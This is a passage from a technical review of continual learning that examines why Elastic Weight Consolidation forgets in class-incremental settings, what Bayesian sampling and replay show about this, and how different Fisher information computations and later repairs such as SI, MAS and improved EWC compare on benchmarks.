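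The 2022 study found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, split into ten tasks of ten classes each. EWC scored 76.3%, 21.7% and 8.2% in the three settings. Stored replay scored 76.4%, 39.0% and 37.6%, much closer to joint training in the two harder settings.

Joint training also tests the first assumption. It reaches 98% accuracy on split MNIST in every setting, so there must be a single set of weights that works for all five tasks, but EWC fails to find it.

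### What separate heads conceal

EWC's high scores in task-incremental learning are weaker evidence than they seem, because a network with no protection against forgetting already gets 84% to 87% on split MNIST if each task has its own head. *Continual Learning for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) also found that networks with separate heads retained most of their old knowledge even with ordinary training. The 2022 study also divided the available parameters among small separate networks, one per task, which cannot forget because they share no trainable weights. These scored 99.6% on split MNIST and 76.8% on CIFAR-100, slightly higher than EWC on both.

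Farquhar and Gal had criticised this kind of evaluation in 2018. They argued that if we know at test time which task an example comes from, we could usually train a separate classifier for each task and would not need continual learning. They proposed that a convincing test should have more than two tasks, inputs that resemble those of earlier tasks, one shared head, no task labels at test time and at most limited retraining on old data. Split MNIST with a single ten-way head is the simplest test that meets all five conditions.

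On this test, EWC (in Huszár's single-penalty version) and variational continual learning (VCL) both forgot every task except the newest. Storing 40 images per task improved VCL's results, but the images appeared to account for all of the improvement, since a control that used them without carrying the posterior forward did as well. A method that replayed generated digits reached about 96%. When Farquhar and Gal gave each task its own head, all the methods did well and the differences between them disappeared.

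Another of their experiments shows that the networks could still tell apart the two digits in a pair but had lost the ability to compare digits from different pairs. They trained with the shared head as before, but at test time they ignored all outputs except those for the correct pair. All the methods did well again. Suppose a network responds to a picture of a 1 with outputs of 1, 4, 5 and 2 for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The highest output is for 2, which is wrong, but if we only compare the outputs for 0 and 1, the higher one is for 1, which is correct.

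Separate heads can have their own drawback. On two tasks made from MNIST digits, *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (2024) found that separate heads always preserved the first task better than a shared head. However, with separate heads, but not with a shared head, error on the second task grew as the network became smaller relative to its training set.

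### Why new classes displace old ones

A shared head favours recent classes because the cross-entropy gradient for each output is the predicted probability minus the label. If task B contains only 2s and 3s, the label for 0 and 1 is zero on every example, so their gradients are always positive and every training step pushes their outputs down. B's loss is lowest when the network never predicts a 0 or 1. The same weights also process images from task A, so the outputs for 0 and 1 fall there too.

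The penalty that should counteract this is weakest where it is needed. For example, a model might ignore the image and have a single parameter $b$, the log-odds that the image belongs to the new class. Task A has 100 images of the old class, task B has 100 images of the new class, and the prior on $b$ is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 10. Because the classes have equal numbers of images, the exact posterior for both tasks has its mode at $b=0$, which gives each class a probability of one half.

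After task A alone, the mode is $b=-5.2$, where the new class has a probability of 0.5%. Because this probability is so close to zero, the curvature there is only 0.62. With the Laplace approximation at this mode as the prior, training on B ends at $b=2.9$, where the new class has a probability of 95%. The move increases the negative log posterior for task A by 296, but the quadratic approximation predicts an increase of only 21.

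Making the penalty 15 times stronger would restore even odds in this model. This fix wouldn't work in a network, because the same $\lambda$ also restrains the weights that have to learn to recognize 2s. Even odds also wouldn't be enough for the network to distinguish 1s from 2s. It needs features that separate the two digits, and it can't learn them from B's data, which contain no 1s.

*Three types of incremental learning* hypothesizes that penalties fail in class-incremental learning because the network is never trained to distinguish classes from different tasks. A penalty is meant to preserve what the network learned about the digits 0 and 1 while it learns 2 and 3, but the network never learns to tell 1 from 2. Replay makes this possible by including both digits in training together.

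The exact posterior would also allow the comparison. The likelihood of A's data drops sharply for any weights that label A's 1s as 2s, so multiplying it by B's likelihood favours weights that separate the two digits. A quadratic centred at one setting of the weights cannot describe this drop accurately, because the network is not close to confusing the digits at that setting. Natural continual learning reached 69% in this setting with the same kind of objective by taking smaller steps along the directions that mattered to old tasks, so a quadratic objective does not always lead to this failure.

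The Bayesian argument also requires the same output units to be active throughout. If the network can only choose between 0 and 1 during task A, the likelihood of A's data contains no information about whether the network would mistake a 1 for a 2. The 2022 study therefore kept all ten outputs active from the beginning, although performance differed little when it activated them only as the classes appeared.

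### Sampling from the posterior

If poor Gaussian approximations cause the forgetting, a much more accurate approximation of the posterior should prevent it. *Radial Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) gave some early evidence for this. In a test on pictures of clothing, using one output head shared across tasks, its improved variational posterior retained some of the old tasks and did better than the usual diagonal Gaussian, but it did not solve the problem.

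Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023), in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, went further by using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method simulates a particle moving across a landscape defined by the negative log posterior, with a random push at regular intervals. The positions the particle visits form a sample of weight settings, which comes closer to the true posterior the longer the simulation runs. The method does not assume that the posterior is Gaussian.

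A sample alone cannot serve as the next prior, because the simulation needs a probability density and its gradient at every setting of the weights. Kessler and colleagues therefore alternated between sampling and fitting:

1. Start with a Gaussian prior and sample from the posterior for task 1.
2. Fit a mixture of several Gaussians to the sample.
3. Use the mixture as the prior for task 2, sample again, and repeat for the remaining tasks.

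They kept the problem small enough for this to be feasible. Each of the five tasks was to separate circles from squares in a different region of a plane, and the network had one hidden layer of only ten units. All tasks shared the same outputs, so this was domain-incremental learning. For each task, they ran 20 simulations, each with 1,000 steps to settle in followed by 10,000 more. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

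The network still forgot, performing about as badly as single-headed VCL and clearly worse than VCL with separate heads. A second set of five tasks gave similar results.

Kessler and colleagues checked the sampling and found that the simulations appeared to have converged. The mixtures had several peaks, unlike VCL's single Gaussian, and weights drawn from a mixture were as accurate on the current task as the original samples. They concluded that the fitted density was the weak point, because it removed probability from regions of the weight space that mattered for the next task.

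Their last check could not have detected this problem. Weights from the middle of the posterior can classify task 1 perfectly even if the mixture is wrong further out, where the weights that also suit task 2 may lie. Suppose task 1 makes all values of a weight between 0 and 10 equally probable and rules out all others. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance has a negative log density 1.5 higher at 10 than at the centre, though the two should be equal. At 12, which task 1 rules out, it is only 2.9 higher than at the centre. With 100 such weights, the error at a corner of the allowed region is 150. A mixture can fit better than one Gaussian, but it has to match the posterior's edges in many dimensions from a limited sample.

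Kessler and colleagues describe the experiment as sequential inference with the true posterior, but this is accurate only for the first task. From the second task onwards, they sampled correctly from a posterior with the wrong prior. They also trained the same network with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on all five tasks together and got 100% test accuracy. By Bayes' rule, exact sequential updating would have produced the same posterior as this joint run. The experiment therefore suggests that exact updating would have prevented forgetting on these tasks. It also shows that a flexible approximation can lose the necessary information even in a tiny network.

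This weakens EWC's justification in practice. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' network for MNIST had about 478,000 weights, and EWC describes their posterior with a single diagonal Gaussian. If a mixture fitted to thousands of samples cannot retain five simple tasks, we should not expect EWC to preserve much of the true posterior. But the experiment tested only one kind of density. Kessler and colleagues also tried normalising flows, which learn a more flexible density by transforming a simple one, and found them too unstable to use.

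### When the model is wrong

Exact inference can still give bad results if no setting of the weights suits every task. Kessler and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose only parameter is the mean of a Gaussian with known variance. The posterior has an exact formula, so no information is lost between updates. The data have a mean of $-1$ for task 1 and a mean of $1$ for task 2.

After 110 observations from each task, the posterior is centred near 0, which is wrong for both. If each observation has a standard deviation of 1, the posterior has a standard deviation of only 0.07, so the model is almost certain of this wrong value. Kessler and colleagues call this forgetting, since the estimate for task 1 was accurate until the data for task 2 arrived. It differs from ordinary catastrophic forgetting, however, because training on both tasks together or learning them in reverse order gives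 the same answer.

Kessler and colleagues suggest changing the model to a mixture that can represent two means. If we know which task each observation comes from, we can instead write the mean as $a+bt$, with $t=0$ for task 1 and $t=1$ for task 2. The correct values are $a=-1$ and $b=2$, and exact updating learns both without conflict.

Separate heads make the same change to a neural network. Kessler and colleagues regard task-incremental learning as incompatible with their formula for sequential inference, because the formula's predictions do not use a task label. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* similarly argues that a network with separate heads learns several functions that share parameters, which calls for a more sophisticated probabilistic model than current methods use. We can still give a Bayesian treatment by including the task's identity in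 the input and defining one posterior over the shared weights and all the heads. EWC's high task-incremental scores are then for an easier model, in which the task label settles the hardest comparison.

We cannot confirm in advance that a model suits future tasks because, as Kessler and colleagues note, this requires data from all the tasks. In the published benchmarks, we can check afterwards by training on all the tasks jointly. On split MNIST, the same kind of network reaches 98% accuracy with joint training but 20% with EWC, so a misspecified model is not the main reason for EWC's low score.

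### Unequal amounts of data

In another version of their two-mean example, Kessler and colleagues used 20 observations from task 1 and 200 from task 2. The posterior mean is about 0.82, much closer to task 2's mean. The squared error, apart from noise, is 3.3 on task 1 and 0.03 on task 2.

This is what Bayes' rule should do, since it gives every observation the same weight. The average error per observation is 0.33, compared with 1 for an estimate of 0. But benchmarks usually average over tasks, which raises the error to 1.67, while an estimate of 0 still has an error of 1. A network can therefore appear to forget a small task because the benchmark gives that task more weight than the posterior does.

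Kessler and colleagues extend the argument to neural networks by assuming that the loss is quadratic, the posterior is Gaussian, and the best weights drift slightly between observations. Each weight's new mean is then an average of its old mean and a term from the new data, weighted by their precisions. With enough new data, the second term dominates, which can cause forgetting. Drift adds to the forgetting because it weakens old evidence at every step, much like the discount in online EWC. Without drift, an imbalance between old and new data would do no harm under these assumptions if one setting of the weights minimised the loss on every task, because the old and new evidence would both support that setting.

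### How much an optimal learner has to remember

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, asked what any method would need to avoid all forgetting. In their framework, a method has the current weights and some stored information, and updates both using only the current task's data. For EWC, the stored information is the diagonal Fisher values and the anchor.

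We first choose a criterion for acceptable performance, such as a loss below some threshold. Each task then has a set of acceptable weight settings, $S_t$. An optimal method always ends task $t$ with weights in the intersection

$$S_1\cap S_2\cap\dots\cap S_t .$$

A small example shows why this takes so much memory. Suppose a model has one weight, and training on task 1 ended at 5. In one case, the acceptable values for task 1 run from 0 to 6, and in another they run from 4 to 10. Task 2 then accepts only values very close to 1 or very close to 9. The correct choice is 1 in the first case and 9 in the second. A method that stores the same information in both cases, such as the value 5 and the same curvature, must choose the same weight in both and so fail in at least one. To handle every possible next task, a method has to store enough information to distinguish all the past constraints that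 could matter later. Knoblauch and colleagues call a formal version of this requirement perfect memory.

Knoblauch and colleagues derive the computational result by showing that an optimal continual learning method could also decide whether a collection of sets has any element in common. Optimal continual learning is therefore at least as hard as that problem. For general sets, the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

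Both results concern the worst case when we assume little about the tasks, and real tasks may have much simpler constraints. Knoblauch and colleagues contrast this with Opper and Winther's online method, which was guaranteed to be efficient only if a single, correctly specified process generated all the data.

The criterion also differs from Bayesian updating in that it requires acceptable performance on every task separately, while the posterior depends on the combined loss. In linear regression with known noise, a mean and a covariance matrix describe the posterior exactly, however many examples arrive. Exact Bayesian updating can therefore take little memory when the model is simple.

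Knoblauch and colleagues argue that their results explain why replay outperforms penalties. This is plausible, because stored examples preserve information about the old loss far from the current weights. But their theorem is about perfect methods, and replaying a small sample also falls short of perfect memory, so the theorem doesn't show that replay is better than penalties.

### The defence of Bayes' rule

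The defence of Bayesian updating is that exact updating keeps every task's likelihood in full. *IBCL* (2023) contrasts this with starting each task from a generic prior, which leaves out the earlier likelihoods. If one model suits all the tasks, any forgetting must come from approximating the posterior or from using a single point instead of the whole distribution.

Replay's success fits this defence, because replay approximates the same formula. Farquhar and Gal distinguish "prior-focused" methods such as EWC, which approximate the old posterior, from "likelihood-focused" methods, which estimate the old likelihood from stored or generated examples. With all the old data, likelihood-focused methods would give the exact posterior up to a constant. When the network is learning its $K$-th task, the stored replay in the 2022 study weights the current task's loss by $1/K$ and the replayed loss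 by $1-1/K$. For tasks of equal size, this is the loss per example that Bayes' rule gives without the prior, except that the loss on old tasks is estimated from one image in 60.

The sample of images is also smaller than EWC's summary of the weights. A thousand MNIST images take up about 0.8 MB at one byte per pixel, while a single EWC penalty for a network with 478,000 weights takes up about 3.8 MB at four bytes per number. In class-incremental learning, using the images gave 88.8% accuracy and using EWC's penalties gave 20.6%.

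Kessler and colleagues drew a more pessimistic conclusion from their results and argued against sequential inference over a network's weights. Their alternative, ProtoCL, represents each class by a Gaussian in a space of learned features and updates the class averages exactly. It scored 93.7% on class-incremental split MNIST, compared with 33.0% for VCL. But ProtoCL stores 200 examples per task to keep the features stable, so part of this gain comes from replay. VCL with the same number of stored examples averaged 53.0%, though results varied widely between runs.

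The comparison also includes HIBNN, a Bayesian method that keeps no old data and uses the uncertainty of its predictions to choose between separate heads. It reached 85.5% on split MNIST but only 43.7% on the clothing pictures, where its results varied widely. So stored examples are not strictly necessary for class-incremental learning on easy data, but the methods that used them were more reliable on harder data.

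A model cannot replay real examples when the old data have to be deleted. Farquhar and Gal give the example of a hospital that refines a diagnostic system trained at another hospital, whose patient data cannot leave the building. A penalty can still be useful there, but its Bayesian justification depends on how well it approximates the posterior.

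## 2019–2026: which Fisher information is computed

A penalty can approximate the posterior only if its strength reflects the curvature of the old task's loss. The derivation of EWC requires the Hessian of task A's loss at the end of training, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the Fisher information instead. Many programs replace the Fisher information with a quantity that takes less compute. They all square and average gradients, but they differ in whether the labels come from the dataset or the model, and in whether they square the gradients before or after averaging.

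### Four quantities with one name

Let $g_i(x,y)$ be the gradient of $\log p(y\mid x,\theta)$ with respect to weight $i$, calculated at $\theta^*_A$. Programs for EWC use one of these four quantities as $F_i$:

| Name | Calculation for weight $i$ |
|---|---|
| Exact Fisher | $\frac1N\sum_x\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,g_i(x,y)^2$ |
| Sampled Fisher | $\frac1N\sum_x g_i(x,\tilde y)^2$, with one label $\tilde y$ per input drawn from $p(y\mid x)$ |
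| Empirical Fisher | $\frac1N\sum_x g_i(x,y_x)^2$, where $y_x$ is the label in the dataset |
| Squared mini-batch gradient | the average over batches of $\big(\frac1b\sum_{x} g_i(x,y_x)\big)^2$, with $b$ examples in each batch |

The sampled Fisher equals the exact Fisher on average over the random draws, while the empirical Fisher generally differs from it. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, warn that the name "empirical Fisher" is misleading because the labels come from the data and not from the model's predictions. Statisticians often use the same name for the table's exact Fisher.

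The squared mini-batch gradient does not estimate the Fisher information, because gradients of opposite sign cancel before squaring. In the coin example, the gradient is $0.2$ for each head and $-0.8$ for each tail. If we divide the ten throws into two batches of five, each with four heads and one tail, both batch gradients are zero, so the coin's log-odds would get no protection.

With random batches from a large dataset, the cancellation is incomplete. If $M$ is the average squared gradient and $\bar g$ the average gradient, the expected value is

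$$\frac{M}{b}+\Big(1-\frac1b\Big)\bar g^{\,2}.$$

At an optimum of the unpenalised loss, $\bar g=0$ and the result is the empirical Fisher divided by the batch size, which is harmless because a larger $\lambda$ can undo the division. If training stopped early, the second term matters too. With $M=1$, $\bar g=0.1$ and $b=128$, it makes up 56% of the total, so the penalty partly protects weights that training on task A was still changing.

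### When the exact Fisher equals the Hessian

By the chain rule, the Hessian of one example's loss has two parts. Let $z_k$ be the network's raw output for class $k$, $p_k$ the predicted probability and $y_k$ the label, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. For cross-entropy,

$$\nabla^2\ell=\sum_{k,l}\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial z_k\,\partial z_l}\,\nabla z_k\,\nabla z_l^{\top}+\sum_k(p_k-y_k)\,\nabla^2 z_k .$$

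The first part, the Gauss–Newton matrix, does not depend on the label and equals the exact Fisher for that input. The second part is the error from using the Fisher in place of the Hessian. It averages to zero if the labels occur with the probabilities the network predicts, and it is exactly zero if every prediction is perfect or if the outputs are linear in the weights, as in logistic regression. Kunstner and colleagues bound the error by the total size of the differences $p_k-y_k$, provided the outputs do not curve too sharply as the weights change.

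No such bound holds for the empirical Fisher. In least-squares regression with residuals $r_n$ and predictions $f_n$, the exact Fisher is $\sum_n\nabla f_n\nabla f_n^{\top}$, while the empirical Fisher is $\sum_n r_n^2\,\nabla f_n\nabla f_n^{\top}$. As the fit improves, the exact Fisher approaches the Hessian, but the empirical Fisher approaches zero. An example with a residual of 0.1 contributes only a hundredth as much to the empirical Fisher as to the exact Fisher.

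### Confident predictions and wrong labels

The same thing happens in a two-class classifier whose single output is the logit $z$, the log-odds of class 1. If the classifier gives class 1 a probability of $p$, the gradient of the log probability with respect to $z$ is $1-p$ for label 1 and $-p$ for label 0. The exact Fisher of the logit is $p(1-p)$, as with the coin, and this is also the second derivative of the loss. The empirical Fisher uses only the label in the dataset, so it is $(1-p)^2$ if that label is 1 and $p^2$ if it is 0.

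| Probability given to the dataset's label | Exact Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |

At a probability of 0.99, the exact Fisher is 99 times the empirical one. As the network becomes more confident and the remaining probability $\varepsilon$ falls, the exact Fisher shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and the empirical Fisher in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. The empirical Fisher therefore protects task A less when the network has learned it better.

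The last row of the table describes an example that is mislabelled or that the network gets badly wrong. In the empirical Fisher, this example counts 9,801 times as much as a correctly labelled one at the same confidence. If the network gives class 1 a probability of 0.99 on each of 100 examples, and one of them is labelled 0, the empirical Fisher averages 0.0099. This is exactly the right value, but the example labelled 0 supplies 99% of it. The penalty will therefore mostly protect the weights that affect the network's output on that example.

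Sampling labels gives the correct Fisher information on average, but the estimate is noisy. If one of two labels has a probability of 0.99, there is a 37% chance that the other never comes up in 100 draws, and the estimate is then 0.0001. Summing over both labels removes this noise.

### The case against the empirical Fisher

Kunstner and colleagues show that the empirical Fisher converges to the exact Fisher near a minimum only if two further conditions hold. Some setting of the weights must reproduce the true label probabilities, and there must be enough data, relative to the network's capacity, to find it. People who use the empirical Fisher often justify it by this convergence, but simple models tend to fail the first condition, and large networks tend to fail the second because they can fit their training labels almost perfectly. The individual gradients are then close to zero, while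 the Hessian generally is not.

A model can also perform well without being correctly specified. In the paper's logistic regression examples, the empirical Fisher approximated the Fisher well for a correctly specified model with 73% accuracy, but poorly for misspecified models with at least 85% accuracy, even at the minimum and with plenty of data.

Kunstner and colleagues' experiments concern optimisation, where an algorithm divides the gradient by a curvature matrix to choose its next step. On a small regression problem about house prices, steps based on the empirical Fisher pointed in almost the opposite direction to steps based on the exact Fisher. EWC uses the matrix differently, so these results don't show how much harm the empirical Fisher does in EWC. They mention EWC as a method that other programmers have reimplemented with the empirical Fisher, and see little excuse for this, since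 drawing one label from the model takes no more computation than looking up the label in the dataset.

Martens had already warned in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) that the empirical Fisher is considerably less useful as a curvature matrix. The terminology is still unsettled. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) defines "the Fisher Information Matrix" with labels from the data distribution, and *Fishers for Free?* explicitly drops the word "empirical" because the empirical Fisher is the standard choice in many applications.

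### How much the choice matters for EWC

Van de Ven compared the alternatives within EWC itself on two task-incremental tests, split MNIST and split CIFAR-10. The latter divides ten classes of small photographs into five pairs. The table gives the average accuracy over 30 runs, with the best $\lambda$ for each version.

| Version | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 85.4% | 69.5% |
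| Exact Fisher, all data | 99.1% | 84.9% |
| Exact Fisher, 500 examples per task | 98.9% | 84.6% |
| Sampled Fisher | 99.1% | 83.8% |
| Empirical Fisher | 99.1% | 83.3% |
| Squared mini-batch gradients | 99.1% | 83.4% |

On split MNIST, the choice of Fisher computation made no real difference once $\lambda$ was tuned. On split CIFAR-10, the exact Fisher scored about 1.5 points higher than the two versions that use the dataset's labels. Van de Ven calls the differences significant, but each average has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the evidence is modest unless the runs were closely matched. All the penalties scored about 14 points higher than using no penalty.

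The exact Fisher from 500 examples scored higher than the sampled Fisher from all the data, as we might expect if sampled labels are noisy for confident predictions. It also took no longer to compute than squared mini-batch gradients. Van de Ven therefore recommends saving time by using fewer examples instead of a cruder formula.

The best $\lambda$ was far larger with squared mini-batch gradients than with the exact Fisher. (Van de Ven's formula sums the gradients in each batch, but the larger $\lambda$ suggests that his code averaged them.) A researcher who copies $\lambda$ from a paper that computed the Fisher differently may use a penalty hundreds of times too weak.

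Avalanche and PyCIL, two popular libraries for continual learning, both square mini-batch gradients. Van de Ven thinks this is probably the most common version in the literature. Many published EWC scores may therefore rely on a quantity that neither Kirkpatrick and colleagues nor Huszár derived.

The program for *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) calculates Fisher values by squaring mini-batch gradients. When it did this after training converged, the penalty was about a ten-thousandth of the loss on the data. The paper therefore calculates the values at the tenth epoch of each training phase, while the gradients are still large. A larger $\lambda$ might have solved the problem while keeping the assumption that the values come from the optimum.

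### Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses

Synaptic Intelligence (SI) and Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) use the same quadratic penalty as EWC, but their importance scores have no Bayesian derivation. Both did slightly better than EWC on permuted MNIST. To estimate how much a weight reduced the loss, SI multiplies the weight's gradient by the change in the weight at every training step and adds up the products. It then divides the total by the square of the weight's overall change, plus a small constant. The MAS score is the average absolute derivative of the output's squared length with respect to the weight.

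Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, argues that both scores are close to the square root of the Fisher information. In SI, this results from an unintended bias. SI multiplies each step by the gradient and uses the same mini-batch to compute both, so the product includes the square of the gradient noise, which does not average to zero. If the true gradient is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, then with a learning rate of 1 the product should average 0.01, but it averages 1.01. Benzing found that this bias was five to six times as large as the quantity SI was meant to measure.

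The square root comes from the Adam optimiser, which divides each step by $\sqrt v$, where $v$ is a running average of squared mini-batch gradients. Each product is then roughly a squared gradient divided by $\sqrt v$, and the sum behaves like $v/\sqrt v=\sqrt v$. On permuted MNIST, the correlation between SI's scores and $\sqrt v$ was almost 1. A strong penalty weakened the correlation on later tasks in a sequence that used photographs.

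Benzing then separated the bias from the intended quantity and ran each as a separate method on ten permuted MNIST tasks and six tasks of classifying small photographs into ten classes.

| Importance score | Permuted MNIST | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| SI | 97.2% | 74.4% |
| SI, bias only | 97.2% | 75.1% |
| SI, bias removed | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| MAS | 97.3% | 73.7% |
| Square root of the Fisher | 97.1% | 73.5% |
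| Fisher (EWC) | 97.1% | 73.1% |

The version that measured only noise did as well as the original or slightly better, and removing the bias made SI worse. Benzing also predicted that SI would perform worse with large batches, which contain less noise. With 2,048 examples per batch, its accuracy on the photographs fell to 70.0%, while a score based directly on squared gradients kept accuracy at 74.4%.

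In the two-class model, if the network is confident, each example adds about $2p(1-p)\,|\partial z/\partial\theta_i|$ to the MAS score of weight $i$ and $p(1-p)\,(\partial z/\partial\theta_i)^2$ to its Fisher value. A weight with twice the effect on the output therefore has twice the MAS score and four times the Fisher value, which is why MAS resembles the square root of the Fisher. Benzing measured correlations between the two of about 0.9 on permuted MNIST and nearly 1 on the photographs.

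These results weaken one argument against the Bayesian explanation. SI and MAS had seemed to show that importance scores unrelated to a posterior work just as well as EWC's, but their success is not evidence against the explanation if their scores track the Fisher information.

But the Laplace approximation requires the Fisher information, not its square root. If two weights have Fisher values of 100 and 1, EWC penalizes a change in the first 100 times as strongly as an equal change in the second, while the square root penalizes it only 10 times as strongly. The square root also makes the penalty depend on the arbitrary scale of the weights. Multiplying a weight by 10 and adjusting the network to compensate leaves $F_i\Delta_i^2$ unchanged but increases $\sqrt{F_i}\,\Delta_i^2$ tenfold. Benzing acknowledges that the square root has no clear theoretical interpretation in this setting. Yet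 it performed at least as well as the Fisher, so on these benchmarks it was enough to rank the weights in roughly the right order. High accuracy on them therefore can't show that the penalty has the strength Bayes' rule prescribes.

### A derivation without a posterior

In *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, Wiest (2026) derives the empirical-Fisher penalty without Bayes' rule. He starts from the requirement that training on task B should leave the loss on each of task A's examples unchanged. The derivation has three steps, where $\ell_n$ is the loss on old example $n$ and $\Delta=\theta-\theta^*_A$.

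1. Replace the strict requirement with a penalty on the squared change in each loss, $\frac{\lambda}{2N}\sum_n\big(\ell_n(\theta)-\ell_n(\theta^*_A)\big)^2$.
2. Approximate each change to first order by $g_n^{\top}\Delta$, where $g_n$ is the gradient of $\ell_n$ at $\theta^*_A$.
3. Multiply out the squares and collect the terms:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}\Big(\frac1N\sum_n g_n g_n^{\top}\Big)\Delta .$$

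If the loss is a negative log likelihood, the matrix in brackets is the empirical Fisher. Keeping only its diagonal gives the version of EWC that many programs implement.

This argument doesn't require training on A to have reached an optimum or the Fisher information to match the Hessian. It also works for losses with no probabilistic interpretation. However, it has a different aim from the Bayesian derivation. The posterior depends on the total loss, so an improvement on one example can offset a deterioration on another, whereas Wiest's penalty discourages any change on any example, even an improvement.

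The two arguments can still agree, as they do for the coin. Raising the log-odds by 0.1 lowers the loss on each head by about 0.02 and raises it on each tail by about 0.08. Over 8 heads and 2 tails, these first-order changes cancel. Their squares average 0.0016, and half of that is 0.0008, the same increase in loss per throw that the Laplace approximation gives. The match depends on the model's probabilities equaling the observed frequencies.

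The derivation also exposes a weakness in the empirical Fisher. Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, and training on B then lowers the logit by 5. The probability falls to 0.40 and the loss rises by 0.91. The first-order approximation predicts a rise of only 0.05, because the loss is almost flat at the starting point. Once squared, this underestimate makes the penalty for forgetting the example more than 300 times too small. Wiest explains that, in general, the empirical Fisher weights each example by the squared size of its loss gradient at the output, so examples that the network fits well contribute little.

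His remedy, which he calls improved EWC (IEWC), measures how far an example's outputs move away from the set of outputs with the same loss. To first order, this means dividing the squared change in the loss by the squared length of the output gradient, $r_n$:

$$M=\frac1N\sum_n\frac{g_n g_n^{\top}}{\lVert r_n\rVert^2+\tau}.$$

In the two-class model with $\tau=0$, each example contributes the squared change in its logit, whatever the network's confidence. In least-squares regression with one output, the matrix becomes $\frac1N\sum_n\nabla f_n\nabla f_n^{\top}$, which is the exact Fisher. French and Chater used the same matrix in 2002, but with random inputs instead of real ones. The non-Bayesian remedy therefore restores the Bayesian quantity for regression but not for classification, where the exact Fisher still gives confident examples less weight.

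The small number $\tau$ prevents division by zero, but it brings back some of the original problem. Wiest sets it to a hundredth of the median of $\lVert r_n\rVert^2$. If the median example has a probability of 0.99, an example at 0.9999 gets about 1% of the full weight.

### Results for improved EWC

Wiest's main test used a pretrained network and ImageNet-R, with its 200 image classes split into ten tasks. He fixed the procedure in advance, chose $\lambda$ on separate validation data and repeated the test with ten class orders. IEWC reached 66.2% and EWC with the empirical Fisher 64.2%, a difference of 2.00 points (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). IEWC brought no gain on a sequence of language tasks, where the difference was $-0.11$ points (interval $-1.48$ to 1.27).

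EWC with the sampled Fisher reached 64.8% on ImageNet-R, too close to the result with the empirical Fisher to distinguish the two. Replacing the empirical Fisher with an estimate of the quantity in the Bayesian derivation therefore had less effect than giving every example nearly equal weight. However, the sampled version was at a disadvantage because it used only 128 examples per task, with one random label each. MAS scored 46.0%, so the similarity Benzing found does not guarantee similar accuracy in other settings.

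Both IEWC and EWC did best on the validation data with $\lambda=1$, the largest of the five values Wiest allowed. Either method might have done better with a stronger penalty, so the 2-point gain may not be the difference between the two methods at their best.

A broader study covered five kinds of problem, but its settings were chosen using the same scores it reports. IEWC clearly beat EWC on ImageNet-R and on image segmentation, where the score rose from 0.09 to 0.47. It was slightly worse than EWC on language, forecasting and image generation. A variant that gives extra weight to examples with unusual gradients did better on those three, but in the more careful test the extra weighting did not reliably improve results.

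The experiments with wrong labels supported Wiest's diagnosis more clearly. In a small two-class network trained with 5% of the labels flipped, the mislabelled examples accounted for 78% of the total importance under the empirical Fisher and 5% under IEWC. On CIFAR-100, flipping a quarter of the training labels reduced EWC's accuracy from 56.2% to 27.7% and IEWC's from 59.8% to 53.2%.

The paper is a new preprint by a single author, and its results still need independent confirmation. The derivation of the empirical-Fisher penalty does not depend on the experiments, though, and is short enough to check by hand. It obtains the penalty from a requirement that does not involve a posterior, so the success of EWC implementations that use dataset labels is not specific evidence for the Bayesian account.

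### Other repairs from 2026

Liu and Chang address vanishing gradients in classifiers by reversing the sign of every output before computing the importance values. In the two-class model, an example whose label has probability $p$ then contributes $p^2$ instead of $(1-p)^2$. At $p = 0.99$, its contribution rises from 0.0001 to 0.9801, while a mislabelled example with $p = 0.01$ contributes 0.0001.

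They also criticise MAS for protecting weights attached to classes with very negative outputs, which hardly affect the prediction, and claim that reversal avoids this. It does so only if no wrong class has a much lower output than the other wrong classes. Suppose three classes have outputs of 5, 0 and $-5$, and the first is correct. After reversal, the third class gets a probability of 0.993, so its output counts almost as much as that of the correct class.

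Liu and Chang report large gains. On a class-incremental test with 100 classes of photographs, the network learned 50 classes first and then ten groups of five. Final accuracy was 5.8% with EWC, 13.7% with MAS and 58.9% with the reversed outputs. When the classes came in ten equal groups, the figures were 10.6%, 24.4% and 35.0%. The first test favors networks that change little, since one that kept its first 50 classes and learned nothing else could score up to 50%. Liu and Chang also built their experiments on PyCIL, so their EWC baseline probably squared mini-batch gradients. In Wiest's broader study, Liu and Chang's method did worse than EWC on ImageNet-R (56.9% compared with 59.8%) but better on segmentation.

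*Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) deals with networks that learn a change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. Separate Fisher values for the two factors penalise changes that cancel in the product, as in the earlier example of a ReLU unit with one incoming and one outgoing weight. The paper calculates the Fisher values for the product instead.

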